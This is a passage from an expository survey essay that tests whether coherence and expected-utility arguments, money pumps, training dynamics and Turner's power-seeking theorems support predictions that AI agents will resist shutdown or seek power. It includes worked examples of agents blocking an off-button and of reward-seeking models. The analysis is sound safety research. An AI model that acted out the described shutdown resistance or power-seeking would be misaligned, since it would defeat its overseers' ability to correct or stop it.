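
Thornley does not need all of expected utility theory for this. The agent's preferences must be transitive and must not depend on which other options are available. The agent must prefer a higher chance of something better, and be indifferent to moving probability between equally good prospects. It must plan by backward induction, predicting what it would choose at the next step and using that to decide now. It must also care only about the results of tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself.

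Completeness is not on this list. The theorem applies only when the agent prefers one future to the other, so it does not cover an agent that leaves them unranked. To conclude from the theorem that a trained system will resist shutdown, a theorist must also assume that the system has the relevant preference, understands what the button does and can act effectively. The table lists all the assumptions for the claim "the agent will resist being shut down".

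| Assumption | What the argument uses it for | How a trained system might differ |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent preferences | The agent ranks staying on above shutdown, however someone describes the choice | It leaves the two unranked, or its ranking changes with the wording |
| Preferences over outcomes rather than over acts | Blocking the button has no cost apart from its results | Training has made it averse to tampering with controls |
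| Stable goals | Staying on serves the goals the agent has now | Its goals change from one conversation to the next |
| Optimal choice | The agent finds the best option and takes it, even if it is only slightly better | It overlooks the option, or ignores small differences |
| Accurate beliefs | The agent knows what the button does and how to block it | It doesn't realize that a command will turn it off |
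| An agent separate from its environment | The agent is a single thing that the button turns off, and its own acts can't alter how it chooses | It runs as many copies, or can edit its own instructions |
| An assumed distribution of goals | Most goals the agent might have favour staying on | Developers have trained it to want what its users ask for |

A theorist can sometimes calculate how much a conclusion depends on one of these assumptions. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) relaxes optimal choice by supposing that an AI reliably rejects an option only when another beats it by more than some margin, λ. In the button example, preventing a press beats leaving the button alone by 3.2, so the prediction holds for any λ below 3.2. Above that, an observer can't tell which of the two the AI will choose. The calculation uses the AI's own beliefs about the world, which the observer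 may not know. To make a safe prediction, the observer has to show that the advantage exceeds λ under every set of beliefs the AI might have, which is harder than showing it for accurate beliefs alone.

The assumption that agent and environment are separate is harder to relax by adjusting a number. In the usual model, an agent's actions change the world but not how the agent chooses. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski classes some actions as self-modifying and pairs each with an action that looks identical from outside but leaves the agent unchanged. For example, a robot rewiring its own circuits with a soldering iron is paired with the robot only pretending to do so. Without this distinction, a theorist cannot describe an agent that removes its own willingness to be turned off.

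Tarsney represents ignorance about an agent's goals by drawing its utility function at random. The draw is symmetric, so swapping the utilities of any two outcomes gives an equally likely utility function, and every region of possible utility functions has some chance of being drawn from. Suppose there are three outcomes: the agent is off, it makes tea, or it makes coffee. Ignoring ties, each is the best outcome with probability 1/3, so the probability that the agent prefers to stay on is 2/3. Dividing coffee into black and white raises that probability to 3/4, although nothing about the agent has changed. Thorstad objects that training makes some goals much more likely than others, so counting possible goals provides little information about the agents that people will build.

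### Why any behaviour maximizes some utility function

The assumption about outcomes and acts needs the most care, because without it even the randomly twitching robot counts as a maximizer. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, defines utility without this restriction, as a function u that assigns a number u(τ) to each trajectory τ, a complete history of what happens.

Suppose a robot twitches once a second and does nothing else, and somebody turns it off after three seconds. If u is 1 for the history "three twitches, then off" and 0 for every other history, the robot has achieved the highest possible utility. Now suppose the robot had instead spent the third second pushing the person's hand away and then twitched for another seven seconds. Assigning 1 to that history and 0 to every other makes this robot a perfect maximizer too. So an observer who knows only that a robot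 maximizes expected utility has no reason to expect it to resist rather than comply.

The robot can still be described as maximizing expected utility when chance is involved, because u can be 1 whenever the robot has done exactly what its policy prescribes and 0 otherwise. The form can even cover agents that nobody would naturally describe in terms of utility. *Math for AI safety* also describes agents as predictors that act on their environment, with their goals contained in a probability distribution g over observations. Setting u to the sum of log g over everything the agent observes makes this agent a utility maximizer too. An observation to which g gives probability 0.9 adds about −0.1 to u, and one with probability 0.1 adds about −2.3.

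The AI researcher Rohin Shah used this flexibility in 2018 to attack the inference from coherence to danger, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Shah among the critics of modelling preferences with utility functions. Grace (2021) reconstructs the argument in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. Learning that an AI is a maximizer doesn't tell us that it will act in a way we would intuitively call goal-directed, such as by gathering resources. Nor can it imply that the AI is dangerous, because all behaviour fits that description and plenty of behaviour is harmless. The argument leaves open that AI systems might be goal-directed for other reasons, for instance because developers want them to be.

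A second robot wants to twitch as many times as possible in ten seconds. If it lets the person turn it off after three seconds, it gets three twitches. If it spends the third second blocking the switch, it gets nine, so it blocks the switch. The two robots behave identically for the first two seconds, and both are coherent throughout. The prediction of resistance comes entirely from assuming that the robot values the total number of twitches rather than one exact history.

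Grace makes two objections to Shah's argument. First, coherence could make some behaviour more likely without ruling any out. Second, being able to make sense of an agent's acts doesn't show that the agent is coherent, because coherence also depends on its internal workings. Grace imagines an assistant that buys a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to $7 to add morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 and can't attend the classes. Perhaps it wanted exactly this series of purchases. But if it actually wants a good membership and more money, and weighs the two differently each time, it is incoherent and has a reason to change. The example shows that evidence about a system's internal workings can rule out utility functions that its behaviour alone can't. Whether having a reason to change makes real systems more coherent is a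 separate question.

Another reply, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepts Shah's point for every object in the universe, but argues that an agent that is useful to model as a maximizer will also seem goal-directed. We can write down the utility function for one exact history of twitches only if we already know the history, so the function predicts nothing new. The description "it wants to win at chess" is much shorter than a list of past moves, and it helps us predict moves in positions the player has never seen.

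### Restricting utilities to simple outcomes

This suggests counting an AI as a maximizer only if its utility function is simple and depends on outcomes, not on how the AI brings them about. With this restriction, the model rules out some behavior. Without it, the diner who paid a penny and ended up with the original slice of pizza might have wanted that exact series of swaps, just as Grace's traveller who pays to fly to Paris and pays again to fly home may have wanted a trip. But if utility depends only on the final slice and the money left over, and more money is better, the diner has made a mistake, because no such utility function ranks the slice minus a penny above the same slice.

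The restriction is hard to state exactly. A reader's comment under *What are we assuming about utility functions?* considers three versions and rejects them all. Requiring low complexity would exclude human values, which are complicated. Requiring the utility function to depend only on the present state of the world would exclude them too, because human values concern whole histories: people would prevent past suffering if they could. Requiring that a human could understand the function also fails, because an AI might have values as strange to us as an octopus's.

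The first two objections show that the restriction is too narrow to fit people, though it may still fit machines. The restriction is also too broad to guarantee resistance to shutdown. "Always twitch" is simpler than "win at chess", so simplicity alone doesn't exclude the twitching robot. Limiting utility to states of the world doesn't exclude it either if the robot keeps a log of its acts, because the log is part of the state. Even with coarser outcomes that ignore the log, an agent could rank being off highest or be indifferent between all outcomes, so the theorist still needs an assumption about which goals are likely.

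It is also unclear whether training produces utilities over outcomes. Developers train the same model on feedback that depends only on the result, such as whether a program passes its tests, and on feedback about the act itself, such as a human rater marking down a reply for deceiving the user. *Math for AI safety* notes that a theory that could predict an agent's effective utility function from its training would be an important advance. Even a system that pursues one outcome very well may do so within narrow limits. Ordinary chess programs beat every human player, but they search only through legal moves and do nothing to protect their power supply.

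A theorist can relax the restriction by assigning utility to acts themselves. In the button example, suppose tampering with the button lowers the agent's utility by c, whatever happens next. Preventing a press then scores 9.2 − c and leaving the button alone scores 6, so the agent resists only if c is below 3.2. If c is 4, the agent leaves the button alone, although it remains coherent and would still rather stay on. It violates only Thornley's assumption that the agent doesn't care about tampering. But a fixed penalty protects people only while the stakes are modest. If a future without a press has utility 100 instead of 10, preventing the press scores 90.2 before the penalty and leaving the button alone scores 51, so the agent resists unless c is at least 39.2.

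## Whether exploitation or training will make AI systems coherent

Omohundro predicted that AI systems would become more like utility maximizers as they became more capable. If he is right, the idealized model will become more accurate without being revised, because the systems themselves will change to fit it.

Defenders of the forecast that AI systems will become coherent usually cite exploitation as the cause, meaning the losses that an incoherent agent can suffer in a series of trades. More recent work instead examines which traits reinforcement learning makes more common during training.

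### The money pump

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay $1 to swap any item for one it prefers. It starts with A, then pays $1 to swap A for C, $1 to swap C for B, and $1 to swap B for A. After three trades it has A again and is $3 poorer, and a trader can repeat the cycle until the agent runs out of money. Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump.

This agent takes each offer without looking ahead. Suppose it knew that exactly three offers were coming and that refusing any of them would end the series. It would accept the third offer if it got that far, so accepting the second would leave it with A and 3 poorer. Refusing the second would leave it with C and only 1 poorer, which it prefers. It would therefore accept the first offer and refuse the second. Foresight protects it from this pump even though its preferences are still cyclic. A convincing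 money-pump argument needs trades that harm the agent even when it knows the whole series in advance.

Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, breaks the argument from money pumps to expected utility into three premises:

- Anyone who violates one of the four axioms is open to a series of trades that ends in a guaranteed loss.
- Advanced AI systems will not be open to such trades.
- Knowing that a system acts as if it maximizes expected utility helps people predict what it will do.

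The first two premises, together with von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, imply that advanced AI will act as if it maximizes expected utility. The third makes that conclusion useful. Bales rejects all three. His objection to the third is Shah's, that any behaviour maximizes some utility function. His remedy is to restrict which utility functions count. His other two objections concern exploitation.

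### Continuity has no money pump

Bales, drawing on the philosopher Johan Gustafsson's 2022 book on money pumps, points out that nobody has found one that exploits violations of continuity. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but will not accept any risk of C, however small, to get A. It will pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of C, and will also pay a penny to avoid a risk of 1%, 0.1% or one in a billion. The agent gets a lower risk for its penny each time, so it has no guaranteed loss, though its choices may look foolish. Bales doubts that advanced AI would necessarily avoid this pattern. A system that treats the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad would pay a fixed price to escape any chance of it.

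This affects the earlier button example, in which a fixed penalty for tampering stopped working once the stakes grew. An agent that refused any chance of tampering, whatever it stood to gain, would violate continuity, and no known money pump gives it a reason to change. Its problem would instead be that almost everything it might do carries some tiny chance of interfering with a button.

One response that Bales takes seriously is to keep continuity as a simplifying assumption but stop claiming that exploitation enforces it. This makes continuity what Weisberg calls a Galilean idealization. Mathematicians have developed models without continuity, so a theorist could check whether a conclusion holds in one of them. Bales warns that these models constrain an agent's preferences less and may therefore predict less.

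### Whether avoiding exploitation is worth the cost

Competition has not made companies coherent. Bales describes a board whose members, Alice, Bob and Carol, decide by majority vote. Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Each member's preferences can be transitive, yet the board's preferences are cyclic. Companies in highly competitive markets still decide this way, presumably because few people manage to exploit these cycles or because majority voting has benefits that outweigh the losses.

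To money-pump an AI system, someone has to know its preferences, want to exploit them, and have the right goods to trade. Bales notes that such a person usually has easier methods. Even a perfectly coherent agent can lose money to a fraudster who feeds it false information or a skilled investor who knows more about the market.

However, AI systems may be easier to money-pump than companies. Bales allows that an adversary with access to a system's source code might exploit it in new ways. Someone with a copy of a model could also test thousands of offers in private before making a real one. And an agent can lose without any adversary if ordinary events present its choices in an unlucky order.

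Making a system coherent also takes development effort and computation. Developers could instead put that effort into making the system better at finance, which might protect its money more effectively. An agent can reduce the computation needed for exact maximization by using a coarser description of the world, which loses some detail, or by approximating, which leaves it short of full coherence.

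Bales finds another drawback in the process that Omohundro expected to remove incoherence. Suppose an AI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and is training its successor. To break the circle, it makes the successor prefer A to C. The successor will then pay to swap C for A. The original AI prefers C to A, so it would see the successor as paying to make things worse. A self-modifying agent may therefore have a reason to leave its circular preferences alone.

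Greater capability might make coherence harder to achieve. Bales cites work by the psychologist Keith Stanovich suggesting that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than people do. A more intelligent agent can draw finer distinctions, which gives it more preferences to keep consistent. Bales does not regard this as decisive, and inferring much about neural networks from a comparison of people with other animals would be risky.

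He ends with a weaker claim that seems right. Exploitation probably pushes advanced AI somewhat closer to expected-utility maximization, especially in situations it meets often or where others could easily take advantage of it. The size of this effect remains open, so the claim gives little support to arguments that need an almost perfectly coherent agent.

### The dispute over coherence theorems

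Elliott Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that writers on AI have appealed to theorems that don't exist. Thornley defines a coherence theorem as one showing that agents are liable to pursue dominated strategies unless a utility function can represent their preferences in the way expected utility theory requires. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in a respect the agent cares about and worse in none.

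None of the theorems people usually cite shows that an agent must maximize expected utility to escape avoidable losses. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem identifies the preferences that a utility function can represent, but it is not about losses. The same is true of Savage's theorem, which also derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences. Dutch book arguments do concern guaranteed losses, but they constrain only an agent's degrees of belief. The complete class theorem comes closest, because it links avoiding dominated policies to maximizing expected utility, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

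Critics reply that these are real theorems related to coherence and that Thornley's definition is too narrow. This part of the dispute is mostly about terminology. The important question for AI is whether anything forces an agent to have complete preferences. Gustafsson's money-pump arguments for the other axioms assume completeness, so they don't apply to an agent with incomplete preferences.

Thornley distinguishes incomplete preferences from indifference by slightly improving one option. An agent that is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer the first if somebody adds a dollar to it. But an agent that cannot rank a Fabergé egg against a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to rank them when the egg comes with an extra dollar.

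This insensitivity to small changes makes a loss possible. Suppose an agent starts with the egg and $1. It swaps them for the album, though it has no preference between the two options, and then swaps the album for the egg alone, losing $1. To prevent this, Thornley proposes that the agent remember what it has turned down and never choose anything worse than that. Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable incomplete preferences* also defends agents of this kind.

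The table compares two agents that start with the egg and $1. Neither can rank the egg against the album, and adding or subtracting a few dollars doesn't change that. Both accept any swap between unranked options unless the memory rule forbids it.

| Offer | Agent without memory | Agent with memory |
|---|---|---|
| The album | Accepts | Accepts |
| The egg alone | Accepts, and is $1 worse off than at the start | Refuses, because it turned down the egg and $1 |
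| The egg and $2 | Accepts | Accepts |
| The album, at a cost of $1 | Accepts, and ends with the album minus $1 | Refuses, because it turned down the album for free, and ends with the egg and $2 |

The agent without memory ends up with something worse than the album it held earlier. The agent with memory loses nothing by its own standards, even though it still can't rank the egg against the album.

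The rule would fail if every option left to the agent were worse than something it had turned down. Thornley proves that this won't happen to an agent that has transitive strict preferences, knows what trades are coming and plans backwards from the end. Such an agent will not enter a series of choices in which every possible result is worse than something it could have had at the start. An agent that doesn't know what trades are coming can still end up with such a result, but so can an expected-utility maximizer.

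### Whether incomplete preferences would last

An agent that cares about money has a reason to object to a swap between options it doesn't rank if the swap is one step in a series that costs it money. This counts against the view of some defenders of coherence arguments, who say that an agent can't object to such swaps, so a trader can always complete a money pump.

Other critics suspect that an agent with the memory rule will gradually come to behave as if its preferences were complete. They are partly right. After the first trade in the table, the agent refuses to exchange the album for the egg, although it can't rank them. The more options it turns down, the more such refusals an observer will see. But the rule leaves some choices open. Right after the first trade, the agent could still trade the album for the egg and $1, because that isn't worse than anything it has turned down. Its refusals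 also depend on the order in which the offers arrived, so two copies of the same agent could refuse different trades.

Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness does work for his purposes. He wants to predict behaviour, whereas he thinks Thornley is asking whether an AI will actually decide by maximizing expected utility. An agent could have gaps in its preferences and still make choices that a utility function describes well.

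Incomplete preferences can also lead an agent to miss gains. Suppose an agent cares about speed and safety but has no exchange rate between them. It prefers one option to another only if the first is better in one respect and no worse in the other. A coin toss determines which trade the agent is offered. If the coin lands heads, the agent can gain 3 points of speed and lose 1 of safety. If it lands tails, the agent can gain 3 points of safety and lose 1 of speed. An agent that sticks with what it has whenever it can't rank two options will refuse both offers. But accepting whichever offer comes up gains 1 point of each on average, so before the toss the agent prefers that policy to refusing both.

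If the agent adopts the policy, it will act as if it had an exchange rate between speed and safety, but the policy doesn't determine the rate. The agent would accept both offers if it valued a point of speed at anything between 1/3 and 3 points of safety. More evenly balanced offers would narrow the range. So the prospect of missed gains pushes agents towards completeness, mostly for trade-offs they face often, and it can leave large gaps in their preferences elsewhere. Any remaining gaps could be useful, because some proposed designs for AI systems that accept shutdown depend on them.

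### What reinforcement learning selects for

Exploitation after deployment may matter less than training, which shapes a system before anyone can trade with it. Training will make a system more coherent only if coherent behaviour tends to earn more reward or comes along with something else that does.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, analyse this kind of selection with an equation that George Price developed for evolutionary biology in 1970. A trait is any property that a researcher can score in a model's response to a prompt, such as agreement with the user. Let s be a response's trait score, T the average score, and ω the factor by which a training step multiplies the probability of that response. The change in the average is

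ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω × Δs].

The first term is the covariance between the trait and the change in probability. It is positive when responses with the trait become more likely. The second term is nonzero only if the same response gets a different score after the training step. It is zero for traits that a researcher can identify from the text alone, but it may not be for traits inside the network, because training can change how the network represents a concept. This makes a goal hard to track through training, since the method used to detect it may stop working as the network changes.

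Suppose 40% of a model's responses agree with the user, and a training step makes those responses 1.2 times as likely on average. The covariance is 0.4 × 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.08, so the share rises to 48%. This can happen even if the developer didn't reward agreement, as long as the responses that agreed also tended to have whatever the developer did reward. Soubki and colleagues call this trait hitchhiking.

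One experiment tested the idea by training a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic. The prompts included a suggested answer, and the model earned reward only for being correct. When the suggestions during training were right at least half the time, the trained models followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. A model that is poor at arithmetic can do better by copying such suggestions than by guessing among four options, which is right only a quarter of the time. The equation also closely matched the measured change in how much suggestions swayed the models.

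Coherence is hard to analyse this way because it belongs to a pattern of choices, and a single response may contain only one. Suppose a developer shows a model one pair of options at a time and rewards it for picking the one that most of Bales's board members prefer. The policy with the highest score picks X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. More training will make the model follow this cycle more reliably. If a single long task contained all three trades and the reward fell with every payment, training would discourage the cycle. Long tasks with one final score should therefore encourage coherence more than short tasks scored separately, but only in the choices that affect the score.

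*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The essay *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. A reward-seeking model works out what will score well and does that, whatever the task.

A simple calculation shows why variety could have this effect. Suppose a training run has 1,000 updates. If all of them take place in one environment, they can all strengthen a habit that works only there. If the developer spreads them over 100 environments, each local habit gets about 10 updates, while a strategy that works everywhere can gain from all 1,000. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, enough variety can make reasoning about reward dominant by the end of training, even if it is very rare at the start.

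This doesn't single out reward-seeking. A commenter on *Physics of RL* points out that arithmetic also generalizes well across environments, and it isn't reward-seeking. Experiments on trained models are mixed. vigji (2026, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*) tried to replicate a reward-seeking result from Apollo Research and OpenAI on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect.

If varied training produces reward-seekers, they will resemble utility maximizers more than systems with many separate habits do, because one aim will guide their behaviour in many settings. Omohundro's forecast could then come true without anyone exploiting the system. But a reward-seeker may be coherent only about reward. It will choose X for a grader who likes X and Y for a grader who likes Y, so predicting its choice requires knowing about the grader as well as knowing that it maximizes reward.

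The result also depends on how the model behaves when training starts. Soubki and colleagues point out that selection can't increase a trait that no response displays, however much reward the trait would earn. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics, which favour behaviour that is already common when reinforcement learning begins. A model that often reasons about its users' wishes at the start might therefore keep doing so, even if reasoning about the grader would score equally well.

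Bales suggests that advanced AI might have fairly simple utility functions, perhaps because successful agents tend to favour simplicity. But the theory in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) predicts that reinforcement learning moves from simple policies with high regret to complex policies with low regret, where regret is the shortfall from the best achievable reward. In a small simulated grid world, regret fell in sharp steps while a measure of complexity rose. A preference for simplicity may therefore weaken as training continues. Still, a complex policy can serve a simple goal, as a strong chess program does, so we can't infer from the theory how simple the goals will be.

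### Whether learned values stay plural

Training might also leave a system with many separate values and no overall ranking. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) proposes describing language models in terms of cognitive patterns, which are computations that influence what the model does, often only in particular contexts. One example is a routine that makes a robot grab trash when it appears near the centre of the robot's view. Selection can strengthen or weaken each pattern. This description leaves open whether the patterns together form anything like a utility function.

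Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that neither exploitation nor training makes AI systems coherent. Natural selection favours fitness, but it has produced animals with many drives that stand in for fitness. A bitter taste, for instance, makes an animal spit out a berry before poison can kill it. Language models absorb many human values from text, and these often conflict. Someone buying a product may care about its price, safety, beauty, reliability and environmental effect without giving them fixed weights. With 24 such criteria at ten levels each, there are 10²⁴ combinations to compare. Heylighen concludes that no physical computer could evaluate a realistic utility function, and that this rules out instrumental convergence.

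The evolutionary comparison gives some reason to expect many values, since selection for one quantity can produce many drives. But having many values doesn't make an agent incoherent. A utility function can have 24 terms, and an agent that always trades them off in the same way satisfies the axioms. Heylighen replies that the criteria interact, so simple weights are not enough. That makes an exact utility function harder to compute, but a system might still approximate one, as Bales argues about a similar objection.

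Heylighen's conclusion about instrumental convergence doesn't follow. In his own account, a thirsty animal will travel far to find water, although it has many drives and no utility function. Money would also help the buyer with most of the 24 criteria. His better argument is that language models get their goals from users' prompts and have no drive of their own to survive. But that argument is about which goals the models have, and it would matter just as much if they were perfectly coherent. It also doesn't rule out their resisting shutdown, since the chess robot did so without any drive to survive.

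### Coherence and particular goals

Pressure towards coherence has to be kept separate from pressure towards any particular goal. Consider again the agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Suppose A is staying switched on, B is asking a person what to do, and C is shutting down. Reversing any one of the three preferences breaks the circle:

- If the agent comes to prefer A to C, it ranks staying on first, asking second and shutting down last.
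- If it comes to prefer B to A, it ranks asking first, shutting down second and staying on last.
- If it comes to prefer C to B, it ranks shutting down first, staying on second and asking last.

No trader can pump money out of an agent with any of these rankings, so the threat of exploitation gives no reason to expect one rather than another. In a trained system, the outcome will depend on what the developers rewarded, what else tended to accompany the rewarded behaviour, and what the system was like before reinforcement learning began.

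The scope of a goal also affects how much time and computing power a system can use. Bales describes a system that gets 1 unit of utility for every chess game it wins, with no limit on where, when or how often it plays. Such a system could nearly always use more of both. A system whose only goal is to win this afternoon's game soon runs out of uses for them. Both systems can be perfectly coherent, and greater coherence wouldn't turn one into the other. It would make the first system waste fewer of the resources it gathers. It would also make a system that ranks asking a person above its other options ask more reliably.

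## Relaxing the assumptions behind power-seeking theorems

Knowing that an agent is coherent doesn't tell us what it wants, so a prediction that AI agents will seek power has to hold across many possible goals. Informal arguments, such as the chess robot example, make this plausible, and since the mid-2010s researchers have also tried to prove it. Their theorems suit de-idealization because the assumptions are explicit, so a critic can drop one and check whether the conclusion still follows.

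Benson-Tilsen and Soares's *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* gave an early formal model. As Tarsney describes it, the agent divides resources among separate regions of its environment, and fixed rules determine how each region changes and how resources used now produce more later. Most later theorems build on a more general model.

### States, rewards and power

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) models the agent's situation as a finite Markov decision process. This has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and a probability for each next state given the current state and action. A reward function assigns a number to each state. The agent always knows which state it is in, and it follows an optimal policy, one that maximizes total discounted reward. Reward t steps from now counts for γ^t as much as reward now, so γ, a number between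 0 and 1, measures the agent's patience.

In their running example, an agent makes an irreversible choice to enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down. Each room offers two places to go. On the right, the agent can stay in either place or move between them. On the left, it can stay in only one and must leave the other immediately.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

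Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)].

Here V(s) is the largest discounted total reward the agent can get starting from s, R(s) is the reward for being in s, and the average runs over possible reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't affect that reward. The factor in front converts a total into a reward per step.

Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. After shutdown the agent collects the same reward r at every step, for a total of r/(1 − γ). Subtracting r and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ gives r, so power after shutdown is the average of r, which is 1/2. In the right-hand room the agent can settle in the better of two places, so power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two rewards. In the left-hand room, starting from the place where the agent can stay, power is about 0.59 when γ is 0.9.

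This definition doesn't refer to other agents, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know when seeking power in this sense disempowers anyone else. The definition also doesn't guarantee that optimal agents seek power. In one of their examples, the more powerful option lets the agent end up in any of three states, and the less powerful option lets it reach two of those three sooner. The options have powers of 3/4 and 2/3, yet the more powerful one is optimal for only a third of reward functions. For the rest, the agent does better by taking the faster route to one of the two states.

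### What "most" means

The theorems rest on counting reward functions. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates the method with a simplified Pac-Man game that has three endings: a ghost kills Pac-Man, Pac-Man eats a cherry, or Pac-Man eats an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these endings. Two give the 10 to being killed by the ghost, and four give it to eating a fruit, which requires staying alive.

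The general argument starts from the fact that if a reward function makes death the best ending, exchanging the values of death and the cherry makes staying alive best. This exchange never turns two different functions into the same one, so at least as many permutations favour survival as favour death. When Turner and colleagues write that something holds for most reward functions, they mean that among the permutations of every reward function, at least as many favour it as oppose it. They note that some permutations may be more likely than others in practice, which this count leaves out.

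Their shutdown result concerns agents so patient that they care only about long-run average reward. If such an agent could settle permanently in several different states, then for any one of those states, most reward functions make it optimal to settle elsewhere. A robot will therefore tend not to idle forever at one particular spot in the middle of a room, though it may pass through that spot. The model treats shutdown as inescapable, so the agent can't pass through it and tends to avoid it altogether.

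This result requires a patient agent. An agent with γ = 0 considers only the next state. In the two-room example with independent random rewards, it is as likely to shut down as to enter either room, however many options the rooms contain.

### From optimal agents to retargetable ones

Trained systems rarely find the best policy, so optimality is a natural assumption to relax first. Turner and Tadepalli show that the swapping argument doesn't require optimality, only a procedure whose choices change suitably when somebody changes its settings, such as a utility function or the rewards used in training. They call a procedure retargetable from A to B if some permutation of its settings turns every setting under which it favours A into one under which it favours B. If n permutations do this and never produce the same settings twice, then each setting that favours A generates n others that favour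 B, so the settings that favour B outnumber those that favour A by at least n to 1.

Many quite different agents qualify:

- An agent that minimizes utility, since this amounts to maximizing its negative.
- An agent that draws several options at random and takes the best.
- A satisficer, which picks at random among the options that are good enough.
- A quantilizer, which picks at random from, say, the top tenth of options.

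More generally, the result covers any agent whose choice depends only on the expected utilities of its options. Suppose a satisficer in the Pac-Man example accepts any ending worth at least 3. In two of the six permutations, death is worth 0, so the satisficer always picks a fruit. In the other four, death and one fruit are both acceptable, and it picks each with probability 1/2, so it is never more likely to choose death than a fruit.

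Some agents are not retargetable. The simplest counterexample in Turner and Tadepalli is a procedure that picks death whatever its settings. An agent can also fail to be retargetable because it lacks skill. DQN, a well-known learning algorithm from 2015, never learned to leave the first room of the temple in the game Montezuma's Revenge, so changing the rewards for keys and swords elsewhere in the temple made no difference. An algorithm that can explore three more rooms might stay in the first room when keys are worth more than swords, but leave to fetch a sword when someone swaps the two rewards.

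Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods are generally more retargetable, which would make power-seeking more common as AI improves. In 2022 they attributed the apparent safety of reinforcement learning agents to their inability to learn the long series of actions needed to resist shutdown. This explanation becomes less reassuring as agents become more skilled.

The result also depends on whether the agent selects outcomes or single actions. Suppose the player in Montezuma's Revenge will die unless it climbs down a ladder, which is one of five possible moves. A player that picks moves at random dies four times out of five. A player that picks a final screen at random and then plays skilfully to reach it nearly always climbs down, because most of the screens it could reach lie beyond the ladder. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to the difference between turning a steering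 wheel at random and driving to a random destination. An agent that chooses its goal at random therefore still tends to survive, but it may not if it is bad at carrying out its plans.

Missing knowledge can even change which option offers more power. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues describe a choice between a left-hand path with two endings, both easy to find, and a right-hand path with three. On the right, two of the endings each require one exact action out of an enormous number, and all other actions lead to the third. A fully informed agent has more options on the right, but an agent that is still exploring will probably never find those two actions, so in practice it has more options on the left. Similarly, someone in a shop could pick the winning lottery ticket, but we wouldn't ordinarily say they have the power to win the lottery.

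### Four outcomes

A small example shows how much each assumption matters. An agent can bring about one of four outcomes. One is shutdown, and the other three require it to stay on. Its utility for each outcome is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. By the same reasoning as in the earlier example with tea and two kinds of coffee, a perfect maximizer stays on with probability 3/4.

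To relax the assumption of perfect maximization, we can extend softmax, the noisy choice rule from the umbrella example, to four outcomes. The agent picks an outcome of utility u with probability proportional to e^(βu), where a lower β again means more noise. A particular agent's chance of staying on depends on β. But the rule and the random draw of utilities are both symmetric across the four outcomes, so each outcome has an average probability of 1/4. Three of the outcomes involve staying on, so the average chance of staying on is 3/4 at every level of noise.

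Noise has more effect if the agent first identifies, without error, the best of the three outcomes that require staying on, and then chooses noisily between that outcome and shutdown. If their utilities are M and S, respectively, it stays on with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β(M − S))). The table gives the averages of this probability over all possible utilities.

| How the agent chooses | Average probability of staying on |
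|---|---|
| Picks the best of the four outcomes | 0.75 |
| Picks the worst of the four outcomes | 0.75 |
| Softmax over all four, any β | 0.75 |
| Softmax between shutdown and the best alternative, β = 0 | 0.50 |
| The same, β = 1 | 0.56 |
| The same, β = 4 | 0.68 |
| The same, β = 10 | 0.73 |
| Accepts shutdown if its utility is at least 0.5, otherwise stays on | 0.50 |

At β = 0, both softmax agents choose at random, one among four outcomes and the other between two acts. A trained system that must either comply with or refuse a shutdown request may be more like the second agent.

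Counting permutations doesn't capture this difference. At any β above 0, the second agent is more likely to stay on than to shut down whenever M exceeds S, which happens for three quarters of utility functions. With β at 0.01, that proportion is still three quarters, but the average probability of staying on is only about 0.501. A theorem about most utility functions can therefore remain true even when the tendency it describes is very weak.

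The last agent in the table considers shutdown first and doesn't look further if shutdown is good enough. The higher its standard, the more often it stays on. The theorem doesn't apply to agents like this because they treat shutdown differently from the other outcomes.

We now restore perfect maximization and relax the assumption about goals. If training makes a share q of agents rank shutdown first and leaves the others with random utilities, the probability of staying on is (1 − q) × 3/4. This is 0.6 when q is 0.2, falls below one half once q exceeds 1/3, and is less than 0.01 when q is 0.99. Training can also raise the probability. If half of all agents come to care most about finishing a task that requires them to stay on, and the rest have random utilities, it rises to 0.875.

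The softmax noise in the table never brings the average below one half, whereas training can move it almost anywhere between 0 and 1. The conclusion still holds when agents choose irrationally a good deal of the time, but it depends heavily on the distribution of goals, so that distribution is the assumption most worth challenging.

### Permuted goals and Dreamland

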